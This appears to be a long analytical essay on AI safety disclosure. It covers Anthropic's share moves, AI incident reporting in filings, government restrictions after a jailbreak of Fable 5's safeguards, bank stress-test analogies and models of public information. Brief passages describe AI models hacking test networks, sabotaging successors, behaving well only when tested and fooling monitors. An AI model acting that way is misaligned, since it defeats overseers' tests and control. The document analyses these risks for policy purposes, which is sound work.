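| November 23 | About $88 | −1.4% |
| November 24 | $81.91 | −6.6% |
| November 25 | About $83 | About +1% |
| November 27 | $91.88 | About +11% |
| November 30 | $106.45 | +15.9% |

Five daily changes are far too few to estimate β. On November 24, Anthropic fell by 6.6% while the Nasdaq Composite fell by 1.4%, which would give a β of 4.7. On November 23, Anthropic fell while the Nasdaq 100 had its best day since April 2025, which would give a negative β.

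The next calculation is therefore an illustration, not an estimate. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026), the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% on November 30. If α is zero, the abnormal return depends on β as follows.

| Assumed β | Return expected from the market's rise | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 14.4% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 13.0% |
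| 4.7 | 6.8% | 9.0% |

The choice of index matters little. The Nasdaq 100, which did not yet include Anthropic, rose by 1.27%, according to AskTraders' *Nasdaq Gains on Monday but Wall Street Ends November Lower*. Under each of these assumptions, the market's gain accounts for less than half of the rise.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on November 30, but this was not clearly outside their normal range. The five earlier daily changes have a standard deviation of about 8%, so the rise was about two standard deviations. That would be unusual with a long trading record, but with only five observations, the usual 5% test of significance requires about three standard deviations, or a rise of roughly 23%.

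The delay was also partly known already, because Anthropic had mentioned it in its October prospectus. Suppose investors think there is a 90% chance of a delay that would lower the price by 5%. The price already reflects 4.5 points of that, so confirming the delay lowers it by only about another half a point. The new information on November 30 was the six-week minimum, the added aim of better alignment, the 14-day wait and Amodei's proposals for new laws.

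### What else could have moved the price

Index funds had to buy Anthropic's shares on November 30. Many funds copy the indexes of the company MSCI, which added Anthropic at the close of trading that day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Record IPO Pop Has Vanished* cites an estimate by the analytics firm Intropic that such funds could buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. EconoTimes linked the gain on November 27, and a rise of more than 3% before trading opened on November 30, to this buying.

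This explanation also has a weakness, because MSCI had announced the addition well in advance, so other traders could have bought early and sold to the funds. Joining an index does not guarantee a rise in share price either. Reuters' *Anthropic rückt in Nasdaq 100 auf* notes that SpaceX fell by almost 7% when it joined the Nasdaq 100 in July.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes weekend rumours that the company had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them, and some experts thought them overblown. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Cloudflare rose 11.9%, Palo Alto Networks 10.1% and CrowdStrike 8.3%. If investors took the report as proof of Anthropic's technical lead, they may have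 raised Anthropic's price because its models looked dangerous.

Investors also had a new revenue forecast from Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* reports that he expected sales to approach an annual rate of $89.1 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October. MarketBeat, which used software to write the alert, classed the forecast as good news for the shares and the training delay as bad news.

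Many other AI shares were recovering from a bad month. Micron gained 6.7%, Alphabet 7.35% and an index of chipmakers 2.74%. Chip shares fell in September after Amodei called for a slowdown, but rose in November on the day he repeated the call. This suggests other news mattered more on at least one of those occasions. Some investors may also have bought Anthropic shares as a bargain, because they had recently traded below their offer price.

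The delay may still have helped, since 정 reports a view in the market that stronger safety measures had increased trust in the company. But $190 billion is about 20 times what Anthropic earns in six weeks at an annual rate of $81 billion, so investors would have had to change their minds about something much bigger than the schedule. If they feared an accident or restrictions that would cost the company $600 billion, Amodei's announcement could explain the whole $190 billion rise only if it made that loss 32 percentage points less likely, which would be a large effect for an essay.

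The timing of the gain within the day doesn't show clearly what caused it. According to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German market report, the shares opened at $96.71, so about a third of the gain came before trading opened and the rest during the session. Traders usually respond to simple news within minutes, so the long climb looks more like steady buying by funds. But Amodei's essay was more than 4,000 words long, and some investors may have needed time to read it. Minute-by-minute prices around its publication would be better evidence.

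Another German report, *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), concludes that nobody can prove the essay caused the rise. But because the price rose, any harm investors saw in the delay must have been smaller than the day's good news. If investors rewarded the delay, it was a weaker signal of Anthropic's concern for safety, because a careless developer could also have gained from announcing one.

### Studies of more than one event

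Event studies are more convincing when they cover many events, but there are few AI safety events to study. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) examines AI incidents at five American financial companies and reports an average cumulative abnormal return (the sum of abnormal returns over several days) of −21.04%. Other companies in the industry lost 0.13% over three days.

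A loss of 21% would be a powerful deterrent, but this average comes from only five companies and may depend heavily on one of them. For example, four losses of 10% and one of 65% would average 21%. The sample is too small to predict what an incident would cost another bank, let alone an AI developer.

A 2026 study by Jiang and colleagues found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. The earlier warning may have made the incident less surprising. Companies that warn investors may also differ from those that don't, for example by managing incidents better. The smaller reaction does not necessarily mean that disclosure saved shareholders money. If the price falls 2% at the warning and 4% at the incident, shareholders lose about as much as in a single 6% fall.

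System cards are even harder to study. Until November 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares. Google and Meta are publicly traded, but a developer usually publishes a card on the day it launches the model, so investors react to both at once. The companies are also very large. If a card changed the value of a $4 trillion company by $10 billion, its shares would move by 0.25%. If the shares ordinarily fluctuate by 1.8% a day, a researcher would need about 200 such cards to distinguish that average effect from chance.

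### What companies tell investors about AI

Investors can price only the risks they know about. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) examined whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI later caused. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 securities filings from 328 companies, then used language models to sort the incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk. A human coder checked samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages and mostly agreed with the models' classifications.

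For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether those reports mentioned the relevant type of risk.

| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of risk. That same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but Alphabet's filings did not mention that type of risk before or after the incident.

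Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and concentration of power. The contrast also appears within single companies. Alphabet, for example, had warned in advance about the type of risk involved in 66% of its system failures but in none of its harms to society.

A likely reason is that people injured by a faulty product can sue or stop buying it, while harm to the public as a whole may cost the company nothing. But Allmendinger and colleagues observed only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost, so they cannot rule out that some companies hid harms that mattered to shareholders.

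Companies now warn about AI risks much more often, but investors who read their filings seldom learn that an incident has occurred. In 2022, 68% of incidents involved a type of risk that companies never disclosed, compared with 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, and only 23 led a company to add specific details, such as the product or the harm, to an existing warning. Meta, for instance, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that one had already caused trouble.

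More warnings do not necessarily give investors better information. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found companies' cybersecurity warnings used to be associated with later breaches. That link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to disclose the risk whether or not they were especially exposed.

Some features of the study make the companies look better than they are. It counts a general sentence about AI as disclosure, so investors could probably have anticipated fewer than half of the incidents. It also leaves out private companies, although the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. But the databases rely on press coverage and include unproven allegations, and an omission does not mean a company broke the law.

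### Safety records in mining companies' accounts

Putting safety information in front of investors can change what companies do. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Christensen and colleagues, which found that injuries at American mines fell after a law required operators to include their safety records in financial filings. The records were already public, but the law put them in a document that investors and company directors were more likely to read.

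This result gives some support to including AI incidents in annual reports, but it does not show that investors caused the improvement. Executives may have paid more attention to injuries once the figures appeared in their companies' accounts, even if no shareholder complained. Publicity outside financial filings can also prompt companies to improve. Allmendinger and colleagues note that after an independent audit published the gaps between AI systems' error rates for different groups, the companies narrowed those gaps.

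Mine injuries are also easier to define and count than AI incidents. One AI developer might report every attempt by an agent to leave its test environment, while another reports only attacks that damage an outside company. The more candid developer would then look more dangerous. A similar rule for AI would need a common definition of an incident and an outsider to check the count.

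## How regulators respond

Regulators can respond to a safety report in several ways, while an investor who dislikes one can do little except sell the shares. The regulators' options depend on the developer to different degrees.

| Response | What the regulator needs from the developer | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more information | Honest answers | The developer chooses what to stress |
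| Test the model | Access, ideally without safeguards | The test misses a dangerous ability |
| Restrict the model | Nothing, if the law allows it | The evidence is too thin |
| Write rules | Enough information to know what the rules should cover | The technology changes first |
| Wait | Nothing | Someone gets hurt first |

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model will enable attacks that do 100 units of harm, and that restricting the model would prevent the attacks but lose 30 units of benefit from its use. Waiting has an expected loss of 20, so the regulator waits. With an accurate test, it would restrict the model only if it was dangerous, for an expected loss of 0.2 × 30 = 6. The test is therefore worth 14. A truthful report from the developer would be worth just as much, but a report from a developer that says "safe" whatever it finds gives the regulator no new information.

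A test is worth less when the developer limits testers' access. If the testers then catch only half of dangerous models, the expected cost is 0.1 × 30 + 0.1 × 100 = 13, and the test is worth 7.

### A warning to the banks

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to partners such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

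The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks in Washington. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) relied on unnamed sources, but White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes him as saying the two men "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers.

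Bessent and Powell probably acted on what Anthropic had told the government. The company had been discussing the model with American officials, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell considers the meeting "undoubtedly a reflection of those discussions". This is the firm's inference, and officials may also have had their own test results. But officials need less evidence to warn banks than to impose a restriction. If Anthropic had exaggerated, the banks would have spent some money on security that would probably be useful anyway.

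### Britain tests the model

Anthropic had a commercial reason to exaggerate, and sceptics thought it had, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and had launched without leading to a catastrophe.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) relied on Anthropic for early access to the model but could check the company's claims itself. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that AISI had been running the same kind of tests since 2023.

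The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. The second simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

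With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no defenders, and setting off alarms had no consequences for the model. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial plant, but AISI expected models to do better if they could work for longer.

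These results support Anthropic's claim of a real advance, but not the idea that only Anthropic had made one. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in February AISI estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, down from an earlier estimate of eight months. That is nearly a sixfold increase in a year instead of a threefold one. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend.

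Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said in April that he saw major cybersecurity risks in Mythos. At his request, Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from large economies. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) describes the subject of the briefing as weaknesses that Mythos had identified in the financial system's cyber defences. The authorities needed Anthropic for this because AISI's simulations could not reveal which flaws existed in real banks.

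On May 15 the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) stated jointly that current frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do, and worked faster and more cheaply. Their statement was more confident than AISI's conclusion about weakly defended systems. It imposed no new requirements, though the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reads it as a signal of how the FCA expects companies to apply existing rules. The authorities could draw on AISI's tests as well as Anthropic's account. They may also have been following the American example, but the statement doesn't show whether they were.

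### Eighteen days in June

The American government went much further in June, when it restricted two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on June 9. Mythos Preview remained available.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. They sent him to Bessent, and he told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

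On June 12 the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Later that day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get approval before giving access to any foreign nationals, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone by 10 p.m.

The immediate evidence came from another company, but the government also had some of its own. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that American and British government testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards before launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government knew of the planned release and had not objected.

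Anthropic then tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, but Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the report and also thought the government had overreacted. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software ask.

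Officials had other complaints. According to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, David Sacks alleged that Dario Amodei had refused to fix the problem, and the White House also feared that China could gain access to the models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls even before Fable came out, so Amazon's report may have decided the timing of an order that some officials already wanted.

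The government relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 it allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5, and Fortune (2026) quotes a letter in which Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" on the risks. The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but it also made Fable refuse more harmless requests.

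Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers gave little support to the original order. But a known weakness in strong safeguards is still worth fixing, and an official who believed Anthropic was refusing to fix it had a reason to act.

Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for their research. DW reports that Lutnick cited the company's agreement to look for and address security risks as a reason for lifting the controls. If Anthropic keeps its promise to the testers, the government will depend less on the company's own tests of its next model.

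The government's legal authority to repeat the order is doubtful. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground", because the export laws were not written for AI models that people use over the internet. Anthropic did not object in principle to the government having the power to block releases, but it wanted a law with a transparent process and technical standards.

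### Inquiries after incidents

After the break-ins of the summer, regulators on both sides of the Atlantic questioned developers instead of restricting their models. The European Commission sent its information requests in August 2026. Developers write the answers to these requests, as they do their system cards, but the regulator chooses the questions. The AI Act allows fines for misleading answers, and the Commission could compare the answers with the accounts of Hugging Face and METR. This makes it riskier for a developer to leave out an embarrassing fact.

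The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on September 30. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, an incident that gave the FTC more to ask about. American law bans deceptive claims to customers, so the agency can ask whether a developer's assurances about safety matched what its staff knew. To find out, it needs the developer's internal documents more than it needs to test a model.

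### Is candour punished?

Anthropic, the company that the government restricted in June, had said more than most developers about the dangers of its models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher who saw a direct connection between the two. He said that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

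The best evidence for Girnus's argument is that GPT-5.5 faced no such order. An official told Axios that other models did not threaten national security because they fell below the bar Mythos had set. But GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks, and Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on those benchmarks. Officials saw a larger gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models than the benchmarks showed, and Anthropic's louder warnings could explain the difference.

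Politics could also explain the June order. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Dean Ball, a former administration official, could not tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or reflected extreme concern for national security.

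The government may also have issued the order because Anthropic played down the flaw. Amazon, not Anthropic, reported the jailbreak to the government, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access "rather than dismissing" it.

A comparison across companies doesn't settle whether regulators punish candour. The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns* reports that Anthropic came first among nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's July ranking, which grades information sharing among other things. Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, and the June order did not affect them. But a government choosing one of the nine at random would have had a one-in-nine chance of picking the top-ranked company. A developer with a more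 dangerous model also has more to disclose and gives regulators more reason to restrict it, so disclosure and restriction would occur together even if nobody punished candour. And in November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and still released it.

A developer may conceal a flaw even when reporting it might not lead to a penalty. Suppose a developer thinks that reporting a flaw carries a 50% chance of a restriction costing $200 million. If it says nothing, there is a 30% chance that someone else reports the flaw and the regulator imposes the same restriction. Reporting has an expected cost of $100 million and silence has one of $60 million, so the developer stays silent. A regulator can change this by adding a $200 million penalty for concealment, which raises the expected cost of silence to $120 million. It can instead promise to restrict fewer than 30% of the models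 whose developers report a flaw themselves, but then it has to leave some flawed models on the market.

### Lessons from bank stress tests

Bank regulators have faced a similar choice about how much to publish about their stress tests, in which they estimate how much each bank would lose in a severe recession. *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?* (2014), by the economists Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra, reviews the arguments for making the results public.

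The main benefit of disclosing stress test results is that bank managers have a reason to take fewer risks, because investors will charge more to fund banks they can see are weak. Goldstein and Sapra thought disclosure was beneficial overall, but they identified several drawbacks. Managers may run the bank to look good in the test. Investors may do less of their own research, which leaves the regulator with less to learn from market prices. People may also overreact to news that everyone else has seen.

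A bad public grade can start a run on a bank. Suppose a bank can repay at most 60% of its short-term lenders at once. A lender who thinks the bank is sound should still withdraw if more than 60% of the others are about to. The grade gives every lender a reason to expect that, so the bank may fail even if it would have survived the recession.

A regulator can prevent some failures by publishing less. *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Yaron Leitner, 2018) studies a regulator that knows more than the market about banks that need to raise money. Suppose ten banks must each raise 60 by selling an asset. Buyers know the range of asset values but not which bank has which asset.

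| Number of banks | Value of each asset |
|---|---|
| 4 | 90 |
| 3 | 50 |
| 3 | 10 |

If the regulator publishes nothing, buyers offer the average value of 54 and all ten banks fail. If it publishes every value, only the four strongest raise enough. But if it publishes a "pass" for the top seven and a "fail" for the rest, buyers offer the average value of the seven:

(4 × 90 + 3 × 50) / 7 ≈ 73

All seven survive, and buyers pay a fair price on average, but the strong banks sell an asset worth 90 for 73. If the middle three assets were worth 80 instead of 50, the average for all ten would be 63 and every bank would survive without any disclosure. The regulator therefore has to reveal something in bad times but may do better to stay silent in good ones. Goldstein and Leitner found that if banks know what their own assets are worth, and strong ones would refuse a low price, the best grading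 system can be more complicated than pass or fail.

The comparison with AI fails in an important respect. Regulators want weak banks to survive, and grouping them with strong ones helps them do so. Grouping a dangerous AI model with safe ones keeps the dangerous model in use, and the people it harms may never have agreed to the risk. A bank also becomes riskier when lenders leave, but customers who abandon an unsafe model after a bad grade are exerting ordinary market discipline, which doesn't make the model more dangerous.

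A bank regulator can legally inspect a bank's accounts and has much longer experience of what makes a bank fail, but an AI regulator that published a coarse grade would often be summarising evidence the developer had selected.

Coarse grades are still useful in AI, for a different reason. They can convey how severe a jailbreak is without the full description, which can help an attacker. After the June order, Anthropic began drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic, Amazon's method would have scored low for ability because other models could do the same work. A government would have reason to want someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

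The banking comparison applies best to the banks themselves. Publishing a list of the institutions whose systems Mythos could break into would have helped attackers choose targets and frightened depositors, so it made sense to brief the Financial Stability Board privately.

### In public or in confidence

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed sharing information according to who needs it. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive details, such as how a developer trains a model and what it plans to train next. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results, reports of accidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards. A developer would see its rivals' safety information only if it contributed its own, which would give it a reason to take part.

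It is hard to decide which safety information developers should share with their rivals. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a method for making a model behave well can be both a safeguard and a commercial advantage, so a developer could argue for withholding it from competitors. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from a system that protects trade secrets, but that system would also give governments information that no developer would publish.

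Farrell and Gibbons's model showed why a developer may admit a flaw only in confidence, but the public then can't see whether the regulator understood the report or acted on it. Kolt and colleagues therefore want the officials who receive such reports to be independent, technically competent and able to keep secrets. Independence matters, as Anthropic's experience in June shows, because a developer that thinks officials will use its admissions in a political dispute has good reason to tell them as little as the law permits.

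Anthropic partially disclosed the software flaws that Mythos Preview had found. It described some that the software's owners had already repaired. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from the flaw's description but does not reveal it. Once the owners have repaired a flaw, Anthropic can publish the description, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company had written that description by April. Developers could do the same with dangerous test results. The hash would prove that a result existed on a certain date, though not that it was accurate, and the developer would still have to publish the text eventually.

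### Models that only the developer uses

A developer may use a model internally for months before publishing the system card. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) proposes what developers should reveal about such use. It focuses on models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code, producing training data or testing other models. A model with hidden aims could use that work to plant weaknesses in its successors.

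California's law already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and the EU code asks for a description of that use. Neither specifies in much detail what to include. Charnock and colleagues propose four categories:

| Category | Examples of what the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research ability, and the share of internal computing that goes to these models |
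| Use | The tasks they do, how long they work unsupervised, and the share of changes to training code that a human expert reviews |
| Safeguards | How the company monitors the models, and whether it has checked if they can fool the monitors |
| Governance | Who has access, which uses the company forbids, and what it does when a model misbehaves |

The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details. Developers would report test scores with each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. They could delay publishing how an internal model relates to the ones on sale, to avoid alerting rivals to a coming launch.

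Some of these figures would need careful definitions. Charnock and colleagues mention that Anthropic's staff had an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, about twice METR's later estimate of the speed-up in the company's research. The two numbers are compatible, since they concern different models, and a researcher who writes code four times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. But a regulator that received only the first number might greatly overestimate how fast AI research was accelerating.

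If a public report reveals how much computing power a developer devotes to internal research, rivals may feel pressure to devote more to their own. Charnock and colleagues would therefore give the detailed figures to regulators in confidence if even a public summary might speed up the race among developers.

Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality cannot remove every reason to withhold information. A developer that admits its models work for days with little human review may alarm the regulator as well as the public. They reply that the developer benefits from finding such a problem early, because it can then prevent an accident. That argument is convincing if the regulator responds by asking for better supervision, but weaker if the developer expects an order with a 90-minute deadline.

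## Why a shared report can carry more weight than its evidence

A regulator that receives a report in confidence only has to judge the evidence about the model. Someone who reads a public report also learns what everyone else has read, which matters if their best choice depends on what others do. A trader who plans to sell next week needs to know what other traders will pay. A government that restricts a model may achieve little if its neighbours leave the model on sale. Economists call such actions strategic complements, because each party gains more by acting when others act too. Even perfectly rational readers in this position rely on the public report more than its accuracy justifies.

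### Guessing what others will do

John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper beauty contest in which readers won by picking the most popular faces. Each reader therefore had to guess which faces the others would pick, and what the others would guess. Morris and Shin (2002) turned this comparison into a model in *Social Value of Public Information*.

Many readers want to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how risky a developer is. They all see one public report, and each also has a private finding. The precision of a piece of evidence is one divided by the variance of its error, so more accurate evidence has a higher precision. Call the report's precision α and the precision of each private finding β. A reader loses by acting on an estimate that is far from the truth, and also by being far from what the others do. If *r* is the weight a reader puts on matching the others,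 the best choice is

action = (1 − r) × estimate of the truth + r × estimate of the average action

A reader's best estimate of the truth is an average of the report and the private finding, with weights α/(α + β) and β/(α + β). To estimate the average action, the reader needs to know how the others use their evidence. Suppose each of them puts a weight *k* on their private finding and the rest on the report. The reader cannot see those findings but expects them to average out at the truth. Everyone uses the same rule, so the weight the reader puts on their own finding must also be *k*:

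k = (1 − r) × β/(α + β) + r × k × β/(α + β)

Solving for *k* and subtracting it from one gives

weight on the public report = α / (α + β(1 − r))

Suppose α is 1, β is 16 and *r* is 0.75. Based on the evidence alone, the report should get a weight of 1/17, or about 6%. Readers who also want to match one another give it a weight of 20%. If the report puts the risk at 6 and a reader's own research puts it at 5, the evidence supports an estimate of 5.06, but the reader acts as if the risk were 5.2.

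The report gets extra weight because readers guess at each other's guesses. A reader gives the report a weight of 6% when estimating the risk and 11% when guessing the average estimate, because the others have seen the report but not the reader's own finding. The weight rises to 17% when the reader guesses what the others are guessing, and to 45% by the tenth round. The more a reader cares about matching the others, the more these later rounds count.

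### When a more accurate report does harm

Morris and Shin treat the wish to match as a contest in which one reader's gain is another's loss. They therefore judge the outcome for everyone by how close readers come to the truth. The expected squared error is

[α + β(1 − r)²] / [α + β(1 − r)]²

The table keeps β at 16 and *r* at 0.75 and changes only the precision of the report.

| Report's precision | Weight on the evidence alone | Weight readers give it | Expected squared error |
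|---|---|---|---|
| No report | – | – | 0.063 |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 0.080 |
| 2 | 11% | 33% | 0.083 |
| 4 | 20% | 50% | 0.078 |
| 8 | 33% | 67% | 0.063 |
| 16 | 50% | 80% | 0.043 |

Doubling the report's precision from 1 to 2 raises the expected squared error from 0.080 to 0.083, because readers shift even more weight to the report from their own better research. The error from the report grows from 0.040 to 0.056, while the error from private findings shrinks only from 0.040 to 0.028. With either version, readers would have come closer to the truth if nobody had published anything.

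The harm is greater for anyone who depends on the average reader, such as a developer that raises money at the market price. Errors in private findings tend to cancel out across many readers, but the report's error is the same for everyone. When the report has a precision of 1, the expected squared error of the average action is 0.040. It would be about 0.003 if readers gave the report only the 6% weight that its precision justifies.

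More accurate private findings always help in this model. But readers who put little weight on their own research have less reason to do it, so a prominent report may reduce independent checking.

### How common is the harmful case?

Many people took this result as an argument against openness, especially by central banks. Svensson (2006), in a comment also called *Social Value of Public Information*, kept the model and worked out when the harm occurs. Greater precision makes things worse only if

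α / β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 1/8 when *r* is 0.75. Making the report more precise can therefore do harm only if the variance of its error is more than eight times that of a private finding, and the required ratio is higher for any other value of *r*. If readers care about the truth at least as much as about matching, a more precise report never does harm.

Svensson also showed that readers are better off with the report than with none if α is above β(2r − 1), which is 8 in the example. A report at least as precise as a typical private finding always meets this test. Svensson thought central banks' reports would easily meet it, because central banks spend far more on collecting and analysing data than any private reader.

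Morris and Shin, joined by Tong, accepted these conclusions in a 2006 reply, also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, but noted that the second test becomes demanding when readers care about little except matching. If *r* is 0.95, the report has to be at least 90% as precise as a private finding to be better than no report.

They also questioned the assumption that errors in the report are unrelated to errors in private findings. In their example, a central bank has two sources, one of which shares an error with what people already believe. The bank can publish its best estimate from both sources or an estimate from the other source alone. If the shared error is as large as the error in the other source, the combined estimate is twice as precise, but publishing it raises the expected squared error from 0.347 to 0.389. Svensson replied that publishing the combined estimate helps when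 the shared error is set to a more sensible size.

With AI, there is a serious risk that the developer's tests and a customer's own trial share the same error. If a model detects tests and behaves well in them, both will make it look safer than it is. The two results will seem to confirm each other, and each customer will know that the others have seen the same agreement.

Another objection is that matching is not always a contest. In *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, Angeletos and Pavan (2007) give the example of investors in a new industry, who create wealth by moving together because each investor's profit depends on how much the others invest. A public report makes their investment more volatile, since they all follow its errors, but a more precise report still leaves them better off. Angeletos and Pavan show that when incomplete information is the only problem,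 a more precise report can do harm only if people care more about matching than is good for them as a group.

Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that being out of step with the others is a real loss for each reader and nobody gains from it. If that loss has weight 0.75 and distance from the truth has weight 0.25, readers still give the report a weight of 20%. But doubling the report's precision now reduces their total loss from 0.050 to 0.042. Giving the report this much weight is the right response here, although it was an overreaction in the beauty contest.

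The companies that supply AI developers are closer to this second case than to a beauty contest. A power station built for data centres is profitable only if someone builds the data centres, which also need chips. If a public report leads all these companies to expand or hold back together, they at least avoid building some parts of the system without the others.

A publisher can also change how widely readers share a piece of evidence without making it more accurate. Angeletos and Pavan (2005) analyzed the effects of sharing and accuracy separately in an earlier version of their work, *Efficiency and Welfare with Complementarities and Asymmetric Information*. When people already respond to information in the way best for the group, greater accuracy always helps. Wider sharing helps if people do better by acting alike (strategic complements) and does harm if they do better by acting differently.

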